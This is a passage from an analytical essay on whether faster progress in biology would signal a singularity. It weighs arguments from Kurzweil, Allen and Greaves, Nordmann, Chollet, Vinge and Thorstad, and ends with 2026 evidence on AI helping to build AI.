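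Even if biology had kept up with Kurzweil's prediction, its progress would not have pointed to a special date. He writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", so his singularity is a very steep part of an exponential curve. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see, rather than a point of infinity. Ordinary exponential growth and growth towards a singularity, so defined, can therefore follow the same curve and differ only in how long the growth lasts, which past growth doesn't reveal.

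### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that the singularity was not near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045, the year Kurzweil had given for the singularity.

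Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, quotes their comparison of a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, with a brain, in which evolution has refined every structure individually. They say, in a passage that also appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Excerpts in *Existential risk from AI* add that important ideas come unpredictably and sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

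Kling thinks the brake also applies to cancer and other diseases with both genetic and environmental causes. One of his readers objected that a good theory can overcome it, as Newton's did for a world that had seemed hopelessly complex. Biology has had such theories too, such as the double helix, which made heredity much simpler to understand. But neuroscientists have no comparable theory of the brain, and they still can't fully explain even a worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram.

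Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information once its repetition is compressed. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of similar patterns, repeated many times and then adjusted by experience.

This limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but not how hard it is to work out what the design does. Biologists had the full sequence of the protein GAA1, which would fit on a page, for 19 years before they knew its function. A short set of instructions can also build something very complicated if the instructions interact with one another and with their surroundings, as genes do in an embryo.

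Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied instead that people can use scanners to model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered that a simulation requires knowing how each part behaves as well as where it is. AI progress has since come mainly from the third route, in which developers trained large networks on text without first explaining human thought. The resulting models have helped prove new mathematical results, so Allen and Greaves were wrong that such software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

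The brake may still apply in biology. AI Impacts objected that the argument was too qualitative to determine how much anyone would achieve by a given year, and asked for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. By a rough comparison, AI has since advanced much faster than the understanding of the brain, so biology's pace is a poor guide to AI's.

### Extrapolating from two points

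The philosopher Nordmann doubted in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought biotechnology had not yet affected his life at all, despite daily announcements of breakthroughs.

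Nordmann's family remembers a past with greater breakthroughs, while the blogger at Pots and Pans by CCG remembers a childhood with fewer. Both comparisons rely on memory rather than a count. Nordmann also claimed that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", although stroke death rates in rich countries had been falling for decades. One of his readers began with the same impression, but then listed well over a hundred changes since about 1957, including MRI scanners, pacemakers and better chemotherapy.

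Nordmann is more convincing on extrapolation. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute through a brain-machine interface. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters at Nordmann's eight bits to a letter. Enthusiasts extrapolated from these figures to predict that by 2020 such devices would be as fast as speech, which is around 6,000 bits a minute by the same conversion. But many curves fit two points. A straight line gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential gives 1.4 million.

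The enthusiasts were too optimistic, though not absurdly so. In 2023, two American teams reported that brain implants let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann had written that faster devices would require knowing much more about how thoughts correspond to brain activity. The teams largely avoided this requirement by training software to recognise the patterns that accompanied attempted speech.

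He made a similar point about the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood. He argued that doctors already had more measurements than they could use and needed better knowledge of disease to interpret them, whereas visionaries expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis. Biology's experience with cheap sequencing has largely supported his view.

The reader who listed the changes since 1957 also argued that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, "not a necessary condition". The reader thought a singularity depended on whether people could build a self-improving AI. That is a good defence of the intelligence explosion, but it also removes the reason for citing faster biology.

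### Linear progress from growing effort

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet offered a model of why science might not accelerate. By his estimate, the number of scientists grew tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, yet the understanding of physics improved no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He thinks that growing effort and growing difficulty cancel out, so the rate of discovery stays constant.

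He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and picked the remaining discoveries that gave the greatest total importance. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries had an average total importance of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

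Chollet is mistaken that this decline is exponential, and that an exponential decline would let an exponentially growing number of researchers make linear progress. An exponential decline from 801 to 310 would continue to 120, not 246. And if each researcher achieved a fixed fraction of what the last one did, the total would approach a ceiling, and more researchers would only get close to it sooner. For exponentially growing effort to produce linear progress, the hundredth researcher has to achieve about a hundredth as much as the first. That rule predicts 401 and 267 points for the second and third researchers, which is closer to his results.

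He writes that each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. If each discovery takes twice as much effort as the last, and the effort scientists put in doubles every decade, they make one major discovery per decade indefinitely.

Chollet applies the same reasoning to a self-improving AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster but leaves it less to discover about intelligence, so its progress eventually slows "like that of a frustrated grad student". He accepts that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. He answers the objection that new fields keep opening by saying that people find new fields through research too, and that new fields also become less important as the best ones run out.

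All of this depends on Chollet's assumption that the number of discoveries is limited. He admits that if it were unlimited, progress would be proportional to effort. A limit seems plausible for human genes, but nobody knows how far away the limit is for intelligence. If an AI reached it only after becoming a thousand times more capable than people, the limit would not prevent a singularity in Vinge's sense.

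If Chollet is right about biology, a lasting rise in its discovery rate would mean either that effort had started to grow faster than difficulty or that biologists had found a new source of easy discoveries. AI might do both, but more government funding might also increase effort, and a new microscope might also make new discoveries easy.

### A glut of riches or an end of progress

Vinge's singularity requires superhuman intelligence, and faster biology is weak evidence for that. He wrote that without superhuman minds, people would get only "a glut of technical riches". He also described a world without a singularity, in which engineers fail to automate the design of better computers, hardware levels off in the early 2000s, and nothing ever "wakes up". He thought people would probably remember this as a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress.

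He compared this with a forecast by Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent argued that progress in both science and art was coming to an end. Biologists had just worked out the genetic code, and he thought few problems of that depth remained. Four years later, other researchers created the first genetically engineered bacteria, which opened up a huge new area of research. Vinge notes that Stent allowed for one exception, the development of a transhuman intelligence, which he said would be enough to overturn his predictions.

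Faster biology would be strong evidence against Stent's forecast, but it wouldn't help distinguish Vinge's singularity from the glut. As before, the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Future | Belief beforehand | Chance of faster biology | Belief after observing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman minds | 20% | 0.9 | 29% |
| A glut of technical riches | 40% | 0.9 | 58% |
| An end of progress | 40% | 0.2 | 13% |

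The estimated probability of a singularity rises from 20 to 29 per cent, entirely because an end of progress has become less likely. The probability of a glut rises in the same proportion, so a glut is still twice as likely as a singularity. One would have to look for minds that surpass people's to tell the two apart.

### Biology that raises human intelligence

Biology could lead directly to Vinge's singularity by making people more intelligent. He thought improving human minds might be much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested connecting the brains of developing animal embryos to simulated nerve circuits.

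The best results so far in raising human intelligence have come from preventing damage. American companies began adding iodine to salt in the 1920s, and James Feyrer and colleagues estimated in 2017 that this raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. The gain came only once, because extra iodine does nothing for people who already have enough.

Drugs have been disappointing in healthy people. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers either a placebo or one of three stimulants, then asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Chollet's simulated researchers faced the same kind of problem. The drugs made the volunteers try harder but lowered the quality of their effort.

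Genetic selection can in principle do more. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and a clinic can add up these effects to give each embryo a score. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Companies have since advertised larger gains from better predictors. But a child born this way needs about 25 years to become a researcher. Even if selection added ten points in every generation, the gain would be only 40 points a century, and the predictors would probably become less reliable as people moved outside the range that geneticists had studied.

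Brain implants mostly restore abilities a patient has lost. Those that decode speech help people communicate but don't make them better at thinking. In Ord's terms, the generation time of a biological loop is far too long to keep pace with AI, whose generation time can be months.

### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion doesn't require biology to have accelerated beforehand. In an example that Li and colleagues offer as an illustration, not a forecast, AI software starts out doubling its capability about every four and a half months, and their equation reaches infinity in less than 17 months. If an explosion happened that quickly, annual counts of drugs or disease genes would contain at most two figures from the whole period, and many drug trials would last longer than the explosion.

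Past acceleration in biology would not be enough to cause a singularity. If governments multiplied biology budgets by ten and cheap microscopes let every laboratory watch living cells, biologists would make discoveries much faster, but no machine would become smarter. Faster biology would be a sign of a singularity only if AI had caused it. Even then, someone who already knew how capable the AI was would learn little from its effects on biology, which would appear years after the AI gained those capabilities.

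In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses biology to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

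Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Good ideas get harder to find, as they have in drug research and farming. One slow step can hold up a whole process. Engineers run into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat chips produce. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than computing power, since exponentially more computing has brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

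The last reason depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points on an equal opponent goes from even odds of winning to odds of ten to one. If the player's rating rises steadily against that opponent's, the odds of winning grow exponentially. But Thorstad is right to ask supporters which scale they mean. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

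Thorstad also distinguishes a burst of growth from sustained growth. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small increase in a designer's ability can make a large difference, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The same objection applies to biology. The burst of disease-gene discoveries after exome sequencing shows that discovery can speed up for several years, but an explosion would require the speed-up to continue through one improvement after another.

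After Harris (2024) summarized the paper for an online forum in *Summary*, readers replied that standard models of economic growth do lead to infinity if AI can do most work and people can spend the proceeds on more AI, even if ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes the same dispute. Falling research productivity seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth, but the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that growth can still explode if ideas get harder to find slowly enough. A defender of the paper answered that it never treated this difficulty as decisive, only as one of several reasons to demand a strong argument, and that the leading arguments weren't strong enough.

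Falling productivity can't rule out a runaway, because a runaway depends on how fast difficulty rises compared with the number of AI researchers. But the burden of proof is still on those who predict one. Thorstad's examples from drugs and crops are only indirect evidence, because difficulty may rise at a different rate in AI development. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists Thorstad alongside researchers who ask whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. The answer to that question will come from AI companies rather than biology laboratories.

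### AI improving AI in 2026

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson wrote that superintelligent AI, uploaded minds and eternal life within a century were possible but less likely than people commonly supposed. He now thinks events are accelerating, and his example is AI's success in mathematics.

More systematic evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would suggest a slowdown. An intelligence explosion would at first produce an acceleration like this. But this acceleration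 has lasted less than a year, the data come from one company, and a burst of good ideas from human researchers could also have caused it.

By contrast, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

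A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). This needn't contradict the October report. If improvements to AI are getting harder to find, AI's help could be essential just to keep progress at its old speed. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a capability index, and the company benefits if people think its models are improving themselves.

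Figures on how much AI researchers use AI are also difficult to interpret. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of AI agent time for every human working day. Li and colleagues note that this ratio doesn't measure how much useful research the agents did, and that the company's computing power grew over the same period.

Despite these weaknesses, such evidence can change a belief far more than evidence from biology can. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If the sudden fall in loss has a probability of 0.5 if this is true and 0.1 if it is false, their estimate rises to 56 per cent. If Google's steady index then has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the estimate falls to 38 per cent. These probabilities are invented, like the ones for unremarked discoveries, but here they differ noticeably depending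 on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Even someone certain that it was would not know whether the speed-up would grow with each round or settle at a new, faster pace.
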